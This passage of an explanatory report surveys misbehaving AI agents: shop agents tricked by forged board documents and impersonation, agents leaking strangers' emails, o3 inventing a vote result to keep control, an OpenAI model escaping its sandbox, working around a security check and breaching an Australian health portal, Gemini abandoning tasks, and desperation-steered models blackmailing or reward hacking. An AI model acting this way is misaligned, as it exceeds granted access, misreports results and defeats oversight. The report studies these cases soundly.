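In the second phase, Anthropic introduced the CEO agent, Seymour Cash, partly to stop the discounts and giveaways. Cash announced that every financial decision needed its approval and that nothing should sell at a margin below 50%. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved.

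However, Cash was lenient in other ways. Anthropic reports that Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to go easy on customers but approved about eight times as many, or almost 90% of the total. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A refund gives up the whole price rather than part of it, as a discount does, so an operator who tracked only discounts would have seen a big improvement and missed much of the cost. Some of the refunds may have been fair, for instance if an order never arrived, but Anthropic doesn't say how many. Still, it thinks the shop may have started making money in spite of Cash, its CEO. Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, so they were likely to find the same requests reasonable.

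An engineer proposed a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and neither agent saw a problem. Cash called the idea brilliant and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere, and he and the shop would settle the difference between the fixed price and the market price. If onions rose to $0.80, the shop would owe him $60. Another employee then told the agents that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law, bans this kind of contract, and Cash cancelled it with an apology for its "initial overreach".

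Few human shopkeepers would know that law, so missing it is weak evidence about whom Cash was serving. The terms of the deal are better evidence. Cash was ready to take on the risk of a price rise because a customer had suggested it, even though the shop had no use for onions and was charging no fee.

Claudius mistakenly announced that an employee, Mihir, had been elected CEO. Mihir had suggested naming the CEO agent "Big Dawg", and a colleague claimed that their entire part of the organization had voted for this name. Claudius accepted the claim without evidence. The colleague then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", and the announcement followed. Claudius was gullible to believe in the votes, but even real votes would only have decided the agent's name, so gullibility doesn't explain why Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected CEO.

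### Three weeks at the Wall Street Journal

In mid-November 2025, *Wall Street Journal* columnist Joanna Stern agreed to host a vending machine in the paper's newsroom. Her report, which To Vima also carries, came out on December 18, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1313*. The machine was a cabinet with a fridge attached and a touch screen for payment. It had no locks or sensors, so Stern stocked it by hand and logged its contents.

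For the first week, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 without a manager. It stuck to the rules while its Slack channel had a handful of members. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962 in a basement at Moscow State University. Claudius eventually declared an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All".

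The giveaway was due to end after a day. But Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, made up a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, told Claudius it had broken the rule, and demanded that it stop charging. Claudius then cut every price to zero.

Around the same time, Claudius approved the purchase of a live fish, wine and a PlayStation 5, which staff had convinced it to buy for "marketing purposes". It gave all of them away. By then it had lost more than $1,000. The headline on Stern's report puts the loss at hundreds of dollars, perhaps because the newsroom returned the PlayStation.

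After a week, Anthropic replaced the model with Sonnet 4.5 and added Seymour Cash. Cash ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius turned down price cuts and special orders. Then Long came back with a PDF that appeared to show the business was a public-benefit corporation, which has a social purpose as well as a commercial one. Its mission supposedly included "fun, joy and excitement" for the paper's staff. She also forged notes of a board meeting, naming people in the Slack channel as directors. According to the documents, the board had suspended Cash's power to approve decisions and halted all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to Cash, who accepted the decision after the two agents discussed it, and everything was free again.

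Both versions gave away snacks, but they seem to have failed for different reasons. Sonnet 3.7 gave in to arguments that would have been bad even if the facts behind them had been true. Even if it had been a Soviet vending machine, it would still have had instructions to make a profit, and a rule about identities in a chat is no reason to stop charging for snacks. The newer agents' mistake was failing to check whether the documents were genuine, since a real board can overrule a chief executive.

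This suggests that the second version was harder to persuade, but the comparison is rough. Anthropic changed the model and added a manager at the same time, and the reporters had already practiced for a week. Stern also doesn't report the second version's loss separately.

Anthropic and Andon Labs told Stern that Claudius might have failed because its context window filled up, which made it easier for the agent to lose track of its goals and limits. That explanation is plausible for Long's 140 messages but less so for the boardroom coup, because the forged documents might have been just as convincing on the first day. Logan Graham of Anthropic added that the model in the experiment had fewer guardrails than the models the company offers its users, so an ordinary version of Claude might not give in as easily.

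### Obeying people who were not the owner

In Agents of Chaos, Shapira and colleagues found that agents carried out most requests from non-owners that did not look harmful, even when nobody gave a clear reason and the owner had nothing to gain. Unlike an agent running a shop, these agents had no customers to keep happy. They still listed and moved files and ran commands on their owners' machines when strangers asked.

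The harm in some requests was not immediately obvious. A researcher who claimed to be running out of time got one agent to hand over the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and later the full text of nine. Another agent refused a direct request for the Social Security number in an email. When the researcher asked for the whole email instead, the agent sent it without removing the number or the bank and medical details.

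A researcher impersonated the owner by taking the owner's display name on Discord. The agent noticed that the permanent ID of the researcher's account had not changed and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent could not see the earlier conversation. This time the agent accepted the name, deleted the files containing its memory and character, and gave the researcher administrative access. The agent was gullible, and the scaffold made this worse by not carrying its earlier suspicion over to the new channel.

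A researcher also got concessions from an agent through guilt, without any disguise. The agent had named him and five others in a public post without their consent, and he complained. He rejected each remedy as inadequate, and the agent kept offering more. It deleted the researchers' names from its memory files and eventually agreed to leave the server, though it refused to erase its main memory file completely. When its owner then told it to kick out anyone who wanted it gone, it immediately agreed to stay.

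The agent may have given the owner's word more weight than the researcher's, or it may have sided with the owner because he spoke last. Shapira and colleagues argue that such agents can't reliably represent whom they serve and what they owe to everyone else, so they tend to satisfy "whoever is speaking most urgently, recently, or coercively". A model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's message as the same kind of text, so a line in the prompt that names the owner doesn't let the agent verify who is writing to it. The owner is also usually absent when a stranger asks for something, so nobody in the conversation speaks for the owner's interests.

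### Whether training for helpfulness is the cause

Anthropic, Andon Labs, and Shapira and colleagues all point to models' training to be helpful. In an ordinary chat, the model should usually help the person typing. But a shop agent gets messages from customers all day, while its operator may appear only in the initial instructions. A model used to helping whoever is typing would tend to side with the customer. Anthropic compares its agents' business decisions to those of a friend who wants to be nice.

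The same leniency appeared in quite different set-ups. Andon Labs, which had tried several models, described all its agents as "very sycophantic" (too ready to agree and flatter). They often gave discounts despite explicit instructions not to. Several of the agents that obeyed non-owners ran on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so the problem isn't specific to Anthropic's training. However, nearly every developer trains its models to be helpful, so none of these deployments included a model without such training for comparison.

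The agents did not do everything people asked. In the office shop, Claudius turned down orders for sensitive items and would not explain how to make harmful substances. In Agents of Chaos, one agent would not forge the sender of an email, although a researcher flattered it and insisted that the exercise would hurt nobody. Another refused to alter stored emails. These refusals are consistent with training that taught the models to help people unless a request looks dangerous or dishonest, and a request for a discount looks like neither. The limits were not reliable, however, since Claudius offered to buy stun guns and cigarettes at the *Journal*.

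Another argument is that the agents improved when they were given procedures, such as checking costs before quoting a price, or reminded to make a profit. This is weaker evidence about training than it looks. A checklist will help an agent that underprices goods because it hasn't looked up their cost, however the agent was trained. If an agent becomes stricter after a reminder, it may only be agreeing with whoever spoke last.

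The biggest problem with the argument is that customers were often trying to trick the agents. Andon Labs reports that people usually made several attempts a day to make each of its deployments misbehave, and Anthropic's staff tried to buy gold bars below the market price. A human shopkeeper facing dozens of inventive colleagues would probably lose some money too, and published accounts mostly describe the tricks that worked. The later improvement is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic credits better prompts with reducing unwise discounts but adds that staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, so some of the shop's later profits may have come from customers losing interest.

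There is little evidence from members of the public. According to PYMNTS, a customer at Andon Market offered to make a YouTube video about the store in exchange for a discount, and Luna negotiated a free sweatshirt for him. A human manager might well have accepted that trade for the publicity. Even at this store, some customers come to test the agent. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes one who tried to negotiate prices.

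PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* describes a less generous deal made by Mona, the agent at the Stockholm café. A man who wanted to give away free coffee paid $952 for 300 vouchers, or about $3.17 each. The deal shows that an agent can meet a customer's wish and still charge for it. Because the man was willing to pay, it doesn't show how Mona would have treated someone who demanded the coffee for nothing. Some agents have also dealt harshly with others in simulated businesses, so training for helpfulness doesn't make them lenient in every setting.

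Training also can't explain why two agents built on the same model respond differently to the same request. In Agents of Chaos, the agents Doug and Mira both ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had the same owner. A researcher separately asked each of them to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. Mira later wrote that it had put more trust in the research context. Training probably gives agents a tendency to comply, and the course of a conversation can strengthen or overcome it.

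That tendency to please is still the best explanation for the store credits and the returning discounts, because the agents had the relevant facts and gained nothing by giving in. It explains the forged board documents and the impersonated owner less well, since an agent without that tendency could also be fooled by them. Better reasoning and a way to verify identities should make agents harder to fool, but would not necessarily stop them from approving a refund that an honest customer wants and the shop has no reason to give.

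## Taking resources, accounts and authority without approval

Some agents have engaged in unsanctioned acquisition, which means using money, accounts, tools, access or authority that the operator did not grant or had ruled out. This goes further than approving a needless refund with money the operator let the agent manage. For example, an assistant with permission to read its owner's calendar would be doing this if it came across the owner's email password and logged in to look for an invitation.

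How serious this is depends mainly on what stood in the agent's way. An agent can claim authority it doesn't have, which changes little unless somebody believes the claim. It can use a tool it has access to, though its operator never considered whether it should. Or it can enter a system that a rule or a barrier was supposed to keep it out of. Agents in the shops and the AI Village have mostly done the first two. In the worst cases of 2026, agents entered off-limits systems during a developer's own training and testing, rather than in field deployments.

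### Claims to authority

During the second phase of Anthropic's office shop, an employee told Claudius that several people were taking items from the fridge without paying. Anthropic reports that Claudius first asked what was missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, although nobody knew who they were. It then asked the employee to become its security officer and opened wage negotiations at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When a colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to employ anyone, it backed off, saying, "This would need CEO approval anyway…"

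Hiring a guard served Claudius's assigned goal because theft reduces profits, and a human shop owner would be entitled to hire one. It reflects less well on Claudius that it mentioned CEO Seymour Cash's approval rule only after somebody had objected to the offer. Still, Claudius stopped after one gentle correction.

o3 was harder to stop. When the Village's agents had to organize an event in 2025, o3 took the lead, and people in the chat urged the agents to hold an election. According to Tekofsky, Claude Sonnet 3.7 voted for o3 to stay on and Claude Opus 4 voted against. Gemini 2.5 Pro accidentally abstained because it was stuck in a computer session. o3 concluded that it should stay on by default, and drew up a list of pros and cons in support of this.

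The viewers then encouraged a public vote, and o3 made up the result. Sonnet 3.7 checked the actual count and found that 9 of the 13 votes were against o3, which then gave up the position.

o3 repeatedly made similar claims while the agents worked on other goals. It insisted that it owned Opus's account on Typeform, an online survey service, and that the account needed upgrading so the agents could survey more people. While the agents tested themselves on their own benchmark, o3 put itself in charge of the master tracking document and logged everyone's progress instead of doing the tasks. Tekofsky describes this pattern as almost "baby's-first-power-seeking" and says the Village's other agents did not insist on being at the center of every project.

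### Tools that nobody had ruled out

In the Village's chess tournament, some agents used Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player, instead of choosing their own moves. Only these agents won games by checkmate, and one of them, DeepSeek's model, won the tournament. The AI Village team describes this as gaming a competition with external tools and lists the tournament among the events that led it to change the agents' guidance and environment.

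The team does not say that it had forbidden chess engines beforehand, so the agents probably broke an obvious unstated rule rather than an explicit instruction. Tournaments between people almost always ban engines, and a model trained on human writing about chess has plenty of material from which to infer that rule. Still, an agent with full internet access and a goal of winning might treat an engine as one more tool, and the operators could have prevented this with one sentence in the prompt.

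Luna's use of the cameras at Andon Market to watch staff is harder to classify, because Luna already had access to them. The OECD nevertheless put the surveillance of workers in the title of its incident entry on the store. Permission to use cameras to catch shoplifting doesn't automatically cover checking which employees arrive late. Luna exceeded its authority only if Andon Labs had meant the cameras for a narrower purpose. Even if it had not, the employees could reasonably object, because an operator's approval doesn't amount to their consent.

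An agent can also use up resources for no purpose. In Agents of Chaos, Shapira and colleagues list uncontrolled resource consumption among the behaviors they saw. During setup, an agent told to check its email and respond when appropriate kept replying to messages it had already answered, because nobody had specified when to stop. The researchers first told it to devise its own way of tracking replies, and eventually restricted it to unread messages. The whole process took several days. Repeated replies waste the owner's computing budget, but the agent gained nothing from them, so this looks like an error. Some participants also deliberately tried to exhaust the agents' resources.

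SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used an outside resource on a much larger scale, leaving roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Outside researchers published the findings in September 2026, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. Permission to correct a page hardly covers filling the site with thousands of posts, though the agents may not have had to get past any barrier, since wikis generally let anyone edit them.

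### The public post on GitHub

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was internally using a model it had designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's evaluation of the model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement by changing how the learning rate, which controls the size of each training adjustment, falls towards the end of training.

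OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack. The model instead followed the contest's instructions to submit results on GitHub. It was running in a sandbox that should have blocked outside access, but after an hour it got out and published its submission. Earlier models had given up on this part of the task.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record submissions cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was evaluating on the same contest. The harm was modest, and the other contestants presumably welcomed the idea, but OpenAI had lost the choice of whether to publish its model's work.

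The two sets of instructions conflicted, so the model could have made an honest mistake about which to follow. It may also have forgotten the Slack rule. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training the new model to remember them kept it aligned for longer, though it does not say that forgetting caused the GitHub post. Neither explanation explains why the model spent an hour getting out of the sandbox. At best, it might have mistaken the block for a technical fault, since agents often run into broken connections.

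In a second incident, the same model knowingly bypassed a security check, so that excuse does not apply. It had been asked to solve a problem and noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private. It tried to recover those solutions from the evaluation's own server. When a security check blocked its first attempt, it worked around the check and openly said it was doing so, both to the user and in its reasoning.

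OpenAI paused access to the model and then built a monitor that follows an entire run rather than judging each action separately. The monitor can halt the session and alert the user. To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model noticed that a computing resource had disappeared. It then entered its user's other machines and tried to enter other OpenAI employees' machines, without a good reason. The low severity rating seems generous for that case because, although the attempts on colleagues' machines failed, OpenAI doesn't suggest that the model held back.

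### The Medicare portal

In the most widely reported case, from June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model was asked to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it sets such questions to train models to find and interpret public information. The model was for internal use only and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

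Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the order of events from documents released to the Australian parliament. Early on June 19, an OpenAI agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then gained access to non-public parts of a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. According to OpenAI, the agent retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the system. The company found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

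OpenAI conceded in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorization. OpenAI says the models were supposed to use published statistics, but the passages quoted by IT-Online do not show whether this agent had been told to do so. Even without that instruction, the agent should have recognized one agency's refusal and a closed area on another's website as limits.

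OpenAI's agents retrieved settings and aggregate survey statistics from a reporting system at the Victorian Department of Health. OpenAI says it is unsure how much of that information should have been accessible.

OpenAI maintains that the agent in the Medicare case was looking for the spending figure throughout. The order of events supports this, because the agent moved from one source of health statistics to another. The credentials are harder to explain, because passwords and access keys can open other systems later and the agent did not need them for a table of spending on skin creams. It might have picked them up along with everything else while searching files for the number, but only its full log could show whether that happened.

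OpenAI's account of whether the model accessed credentials has also changed. In its first email to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had done so. Less than three weeks later, its public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI also said in the email that there was no evidence that the agent had established ongoing access. If that finding holds up, it counts against the agent having tried to gain permanent access.

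Services Australia learned of the breach from OpenAI, which had documented it by August 12 after searching through billions of past runs. OpenAI emailed the agency on September 10, at an address meant for tips from the public. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, calls the breach "not super-sophisticated" and agrees that it might have gone undiscovered without the email. OpenAI has now informed more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents. Outsiders therefore know about such cases mostly because a developer searched its own records and chose to tell them.

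The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code, also began in an evaluation rather than an open-ended deployment. Axadle's *Australia condemns ‘unacceptable’ rogue hacking attack targeting OpenAI* describes two OpenAI models escaping from a closed testing environment.

### A drive for power or a task taken too far

Researchers who worry about advanced AI have long argued that money, access and authority are useful for almost any goal, so a capable agent might gather them whatever its assignment. This makes the recent cases hard to interpret, because even an agent that breaks into a website for one statistic is acquiring access as a means to an end. An agent that is only pursuing its task would likely take what the task seems to need and stop using it once the task is finished, while an agent with a drive for power would likely take more, keep it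 afterwards and do the same under unrelated assignments.

By this standard, in most of the cases the agent took its task too far. Claudius was trying to stop thefts from its shop. The GitHub model made its submission publicly, where the contest asked for it, and gained nothing lasting. Axadle reports that Richard Marles, Australia's defence minister, said of the Medicare agent that "rather than leaving at that point, it scaled the fence", which describes an agent that kept going when it could not find an answer.

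The same explanation fits a smaller case from ordinary use. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a digital intelligence agency, describes an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to do what its user had asked. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not reverse it. The directorate calls this specification gaming, which means achieving the stated objective in a way that conflicts with the user's intent. Removing the customer gave the agent no additional power.

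Some agents have given up access they already had. In Agents of Chaos, a researcher who did not own an agent called Ash asked it to keep a fictional password secret and later to delete the email about it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested resetting its whole email account. After the researcher approved twice, Ash did the reset and lost access to its mail. An agent that valued access for its own sake would probably not have done this to please a stranger. However, Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, and its behavior is weak evidence of how a different model trained to persist for days would act.

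o3 is the best candidate for something more. It sought control under several different goals, including ones where control got in the way, such as the benchmark. Its memory file also gave it a leader's title, according to Tekofsky, so each new session may have begun with a reminder that it was in charge. That could have kept the habit going for months without any plan behind it. The favorable vote count also fits o3's wider habit of inventing convenient details. Tekofsky does not report it using its position to get hold of anything beyond more coordinating, and it stepped down once the real count was known. o3 seems to have had an unusual liking for being in charge, but a liking for running spreadsheets and elections is some way from a strategy for gaining power.

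The OpenAI model's task also doesn't easily explain why it tried its colleagues' machines, if the company is right that it had no good reason to. But the model started exploring only after a resource went missing, so it may have been looking for a replacement without knowing where to stop.

Controlled reruns could settle much of this. Researchers could give copies of the Medicare agent the same question and a mock portal. For one group, the answer would be on a public page. If copies in this group still broke into the closed part of the portal, the need to find the answer would not explain why. A second group would face the original difficulty, but its instructions would say that "the figure is not available" counts as a complete answer. If break-ins became much rarer, pressure to finish the task was probably the cause.

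The researchers could also leave the agent's access open after it had answered, then assign it an unrelated task and see whether it used that access again. They could offer an agent authority that was useless for its current job, such as control of another team's budget. Long simulated runs of a business would suit such offers, because power can become useful later in the run. OpenAI's replays did not include such comparisons because OpenAI ran them to find out whether the new safeguards would catch the model, not why it misbehaved.

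Why agents overstep affects which remedies would work. If they do it because they treat every obstacle as part of the problem to be solved, developers can reward them for stopping and reporting failure, and can train them to keep their instructions in mind. Neither measure would do much to stop an agent that wanted access for later use, and such an agent would have a reason to behave well while it was being watched. Restricting what agents can access helps in both cases. OpenAI now blocks live internet access in the research environments concerned and gives its models stored copies of web pages. A shopkeeping or fundraising agent can't work that way, because it has to send real messages and place real orders.

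The earlier models that attempted the speedrun stayed inside the sandbox, but perhaps only because they gave up sooner, so their clean record is not very reassuring.

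## Despair and self-deprecation when a task keeps failing

An agent that keeps failing at a task sometimes starts to write as though it were in despair. A distress loop has three observable parts: the agent fails repeatedly, its statements about itself or its situation become increasingly negative, and it changes what it does, for example by giving up or appealing for help. An agent that misses the same button ten times and calmly tries again is not in a distress loop, and neither is one that apologizes abjectly and then carries on as before. Claudius's alarmed emails to Anthropic's security team don't qualify either, because they arose from a dispute about what Claudius was rather than from a failing task.

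An investigator can look for all three parts in a log without deciding whether the agent feels anything.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro's plea for help

The best-documented case began in late June 2025, when four agents in the AI Village competed to make the most profit from an online merchandise store. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own account in *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, to which the Village's staff added corrections. It first blamed Firefox's password manager for blocking a sign-up form. Over the next two weeks it reported an unresponsive "Publish" button, a drawing program that opened whenever it tried to proceed, a folder it could not reach, and finally a broken terminal, browser and email account. According to the staff, Gemini caused most of these problems itself by misclicking and filling in fields incorrectly, though its terminal did have a real fault at one point.

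The AI Village team notes that Gemini logged these errors in its memory, which led it to expect the next misclick to be a system bug too. An agent that blames the system also has little reason to check where it is clicking.

On July 9 the agent published an article titled "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help". *Why we need a machine sociology #5* (Carrigan, 2026) quotes a passage in which the agent called the article "a message in a bottle" and blamed "a fundamentally broken environment". The agent said it hoped someone from AI Digest would see the article, but it had already emailed the project's help desk and ignored the reply.

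Gemini's situation was also better than it claimed. According to the staff, its store had opened 13 days before the contest ended, nearly a week before the plea. The day after the plea, two staff members stepped in. One found that Gemini was clicking in the wrong places because it was misusing the tool that locates buttons on the screen. They restarted its computer and, as the team later put it, talked with Gemini until it felt better. Gemini uploaded its T-shirt about a day later and finished last, with a profit of $22 from four orders. The winner, Claude Opus 4, made $126.

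This case has all three parts of a distress loop. The misclicks explain why Gemini was slow, but not why it ignored an answer from the people who could help and then appealed to the public.

### Later relapses and the contrast with Gemini 3 Pro

The habit continued after the intervention. Tekofsky describes Gemini abandoning a game it was playing very well because the page would not scroll, when there was nothing to scroll to. Kozobarich and Horwitz report that it wrote to the help desk about "game-breaking bugs" on the last day of the Village's chess tournament. When the staff told it to do its best with workarounds, it called their behavior "deeply disappointing", quit the tournament and took on the role of recording what it saw as an injustice. At other times it stayed on a task but did no work. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a summary written by a Claude model, mentions hundreds of nearly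 identical messages announcing that it would wait, including "The only way out is to act, not talk. I will wait."

By June 2026 Gemini claimed to have proof of a "hostile, intelligent adversary operating through the system". AI Village's *Saving Gemini* quotes the claim from Gemini's "Hostile Environment Manifesto". This time the operators asked the other agents to help and let them control Gemini's computer. Gemini wanted to dismantle its firewall, the software that blocks unwanted network connections, and several agents urged it not to. According to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), also written by a Claude model, the agents instead had it run two simple tests, fetching a web page and simulating a software installation. Both worked, and Gemini formally retracted the theory. The team puts the recovery at nine minutes, though the timestamps in the Claude-written summary suggest closer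 to an hour.

Correcting the belief ended Gemini's refusal to work. A week later, the correction was still in its memory, and Gemini was accepting the Village's goals again. But it still clicked poorly, the problem that had started the trouble, and it was no better at achieving those goals. It had also gone back to blaming bugs.

Gemini 3 Pro worked in the same Village, and the operators report that it persisted through setbacks without expressing distress. But Kozobarich and Horwitz found that it also treated the Village as an opponent that "evolves specific resistances" against it, and that it described managing its inbox as a "war of attrition". It seems to have kept its predecessor's suspicion but not its tendency to give up. That is an improvement for an operator who needs the work done, but it may be partly due to better computer skills, since an agent that clicks accurately has fewer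 failures to react to. Gemini 3 Pro also spent only about four months in the Village, while its predecessor has been there for well over a year.

### "I am a disgrace"

Gemini users saw similar messages outside the Village in 2025, mostly during coding. PC Gamer reports that after failing to fix a bug, Gemini called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species and "all possible and impossible universes", then repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times. Logan Kilpatrick, who leads Google's AI products, replied on August 7 that this was "an annoying infinite looping bug" and that Gemini was "not having that bad of a day". Windows Central reports that a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Ars Technica the company had already made updates and was working on a permanent solution.

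A looping bug can explain the 86 repetitions, since models tend to continue whatever fills their context. It doesn't explain why the phrase expressed self-contempt, or why Gemini wrote similar messages that did not loop. TechRadar's *Google Gemini has started spiraling into infinite loops of self-loathing* quotes one in which Gemini told a user that it could "no longer be trusted", that it was quitting, and that it was deleting the entire project. If Gemini carried out the deletion, the harm went beyond a gloomy tone to the loss of the user's work.

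*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models could control a small wheeled robot in Andon Labs' office, for example by having it deliver butter. During early development, the charging dock malfunctioned while the battery was running low, and the scaffold kept sending Claude Sonnet 3.5 the same instruction to redock. At first the model replied sensibly, listing the errors, giving the battery level as 19% and recommending that a person reposition the robot. After more than twenty failures, it wrote that the system had "achieved consciousness and chosen chaos". It also diagnosed itself with "docking anxiety" and composed a musical about the dock, to the tune of "Memory" from *Cats*.

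The outburst was mostly a change of tone. Sonnet 3.5 had asked for human help from the start, which was the right response to a faulty dock. Andon Labs could not reproduce the outburst in newer models, and Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis after each failure. The lab has also seen meltdowns in its simulated vending business.

The incident prompted Sharrock and colleagues to test whether pressure would make a model misbehave. They led models to believe that the battery was low and the charger broken, then offered to fix the charger in return for a picture of a confidential document on a laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent the picture, possibly without understanding that the document was confidential. GPT-5 refused to send a picture but revealed where the open laptop was. The researchers do not describe a comparison run with a full battery, so the test cannot show that the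 pressure made any difference.

### Measuring distress under repeated rejection

In the field, each model faced different tasks and had a different history, but *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) tested nine models under the same repeated failures. The researchers posed an unsolvable number puzzle or an ordinary question and rejected every answer, up to seven times in a row. Claude Sonnet 4 scored each reply for expressed frustration from 0 to 10, where 5 or more meant strong negative emotion. When an OpenAI model rescored a sample, 78% of its ratings were within one point of Claude's.

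Only Google's models showed much distress. In the longest conversations, over 70% of runs with Gemma 3 27B, an open-weights relative of Gemini, reached a distress score of 5 or more. For every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families, under 1% of runs did. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, so a test that stopped after one failure would have found almost no distress. The work came from a fellowship run by Anthropic, a competitor of Google, and a Claude model scored the responses. Still, a bias towards Claude wouldn't explain why Qwen and OLMo, from two other developers, also scored low.

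To find the source of the difference, the researchers compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the versions that developers train further to act as assistants. The base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed similar amounts of distress when they continued the same half-written answers. Further training reduced the distress in Qwen and OLMo and increased it in Gemma. Nobody outside Google can say which part of Gemma's training caused the increase, and the researchers could not examine Gemini's base models.

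The team reduced Gemma's distress by training it on just 280 pairs of answers to number puzzles, teaching it to prefer the calm answer in each pair over the frustrated one. High-frustration replies fell from 35% to 0.3% across all the tests, including those without puzzles, and scores on mathematics and reasoning did not drop. But when the retrained model had to continue a transcript that was already deep in despair, 38% of its continuations still showed strong frustration. An agent that starts each session with a memory file full of "catastrophic failures" is in a similar position, so better training might not be enough unless someone also edits the file.

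Soligo and colleagues mostly observed self-deprecation, with few changes in behavior. One exception was Gemini Flash, which told a user that it would no longer respond to messages such as "Wrong" or "Incorrect".

### Whether desperation makes a model cheat

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for representations of emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" or "desperate", and recorded its activations on the stories. For each emotion, they averaged the activations and subtracted the average across all emotions. They call the resulting direction an emotion vector. The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. For example, when a user reported taking a painkiller, the terror vector became more active if the dose was life-threatening,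 even though only the number in the message had changed.

Researchers steer a model by pushing its activations along such a vector, as in the role-play experiments on other models. In a test where a model facing shutdown can blackmail someone to prevent it, steering towards desperation raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%. It also raised the rate of reward hacking (cheating to get a good score instead of doing the task) from 5% to 70%. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures and points out that steering changed neither the model's goals nor its understanding of the situation.

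Steering shows the effects of an artificially strong signal, which ordinary failure may never produce. In an experiment cited by Jhaveri and colleagues, models steered along a "pain" direction chose to harm the user in 25–75% of trials. Distressing text without steering also activated the direction, but never led to the harmful choice.

They therefore tested Gemma 3 27B without steering. In 72 scenarios, the model received up to seven rejections or the same number of neutral replies. It then had a chance to misbehave by claiming success on an impossible puzzle, opening a forbidden answer key, agreeing with a false claim or quitting. Misbehavior rose from 49% after seven neutral replies to 65% after seven rejections. Almost all the increase came from opening the answer key, which became 38 percentage points more common. In one run, the model wrote that it had "exhausted all logical approaches"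 and would now open the key.

This is the best evidence that repeated failure changes behavior as well as tone, but it doesn't establish that a state like desperation is responsible. Rejection, unlike a neutral reply, is also evidence that the model's guesses are wrong, so even a calm model might conclude that an answer key would be more useful. When internal readings for frustration or desperation were one standard deviation higher, the odds of misbehavior were about 30% higher, even after adjusting for the number of rejections. However, frustration visible in the replies did not predict misbehavior. Steering Gemma towards desperation slightly reduced its misbehavior, by about as much as steering in a random direction did, though the researchers caution that their steering was weak.

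A better control would reject the model's answers just as often, but with reassurance. Soligo and colleagues found that adding reassurance to the prompts and rejections cut Gemma's average frustration from 4.3 to 2 in three-turn conversations. If the reassurance led to fewer answer-key reads, frustration would be a much more likely cause. If the reads stayed just as common, the model was probably only responding to the information that its answers were wrong.

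The field cases provide better evidence of quitting than of cheating. Gemini 2.5 Pro left a tournament, dropped a game it was winning and, in 2026, stopped working on its assigned goal. Its plan to take down the firewall could have done more harm than any of these, because an agent that believes it is under attack may remove protections that its operator needs. There is less sign that despair made it deceptive. It misinformed people about its computer, but its outreach emails were truthful, and Tekofsky called it the Village's most honest agent up to late 2025. However, Kozobarich and Horwitz noticed that its displayed chain of thought often treated problems as misclicks while its chat messages still reported bugs. Gemini might have known that these bugs were its own mistakes, or the smaller model suspected of rewriting the Geminis' reasoning might have made the displayed version sound more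 relaxed.

Jhaveri and colleagues suggest giving a model a history of successes and failures before testing it. Evaluators usually start with a fresh copy of a model, but a deployed agent may have been failing all week. Adding a history would at least bring the test closer to the conditions in which Gemini went wrong.

### Feeling and imitation

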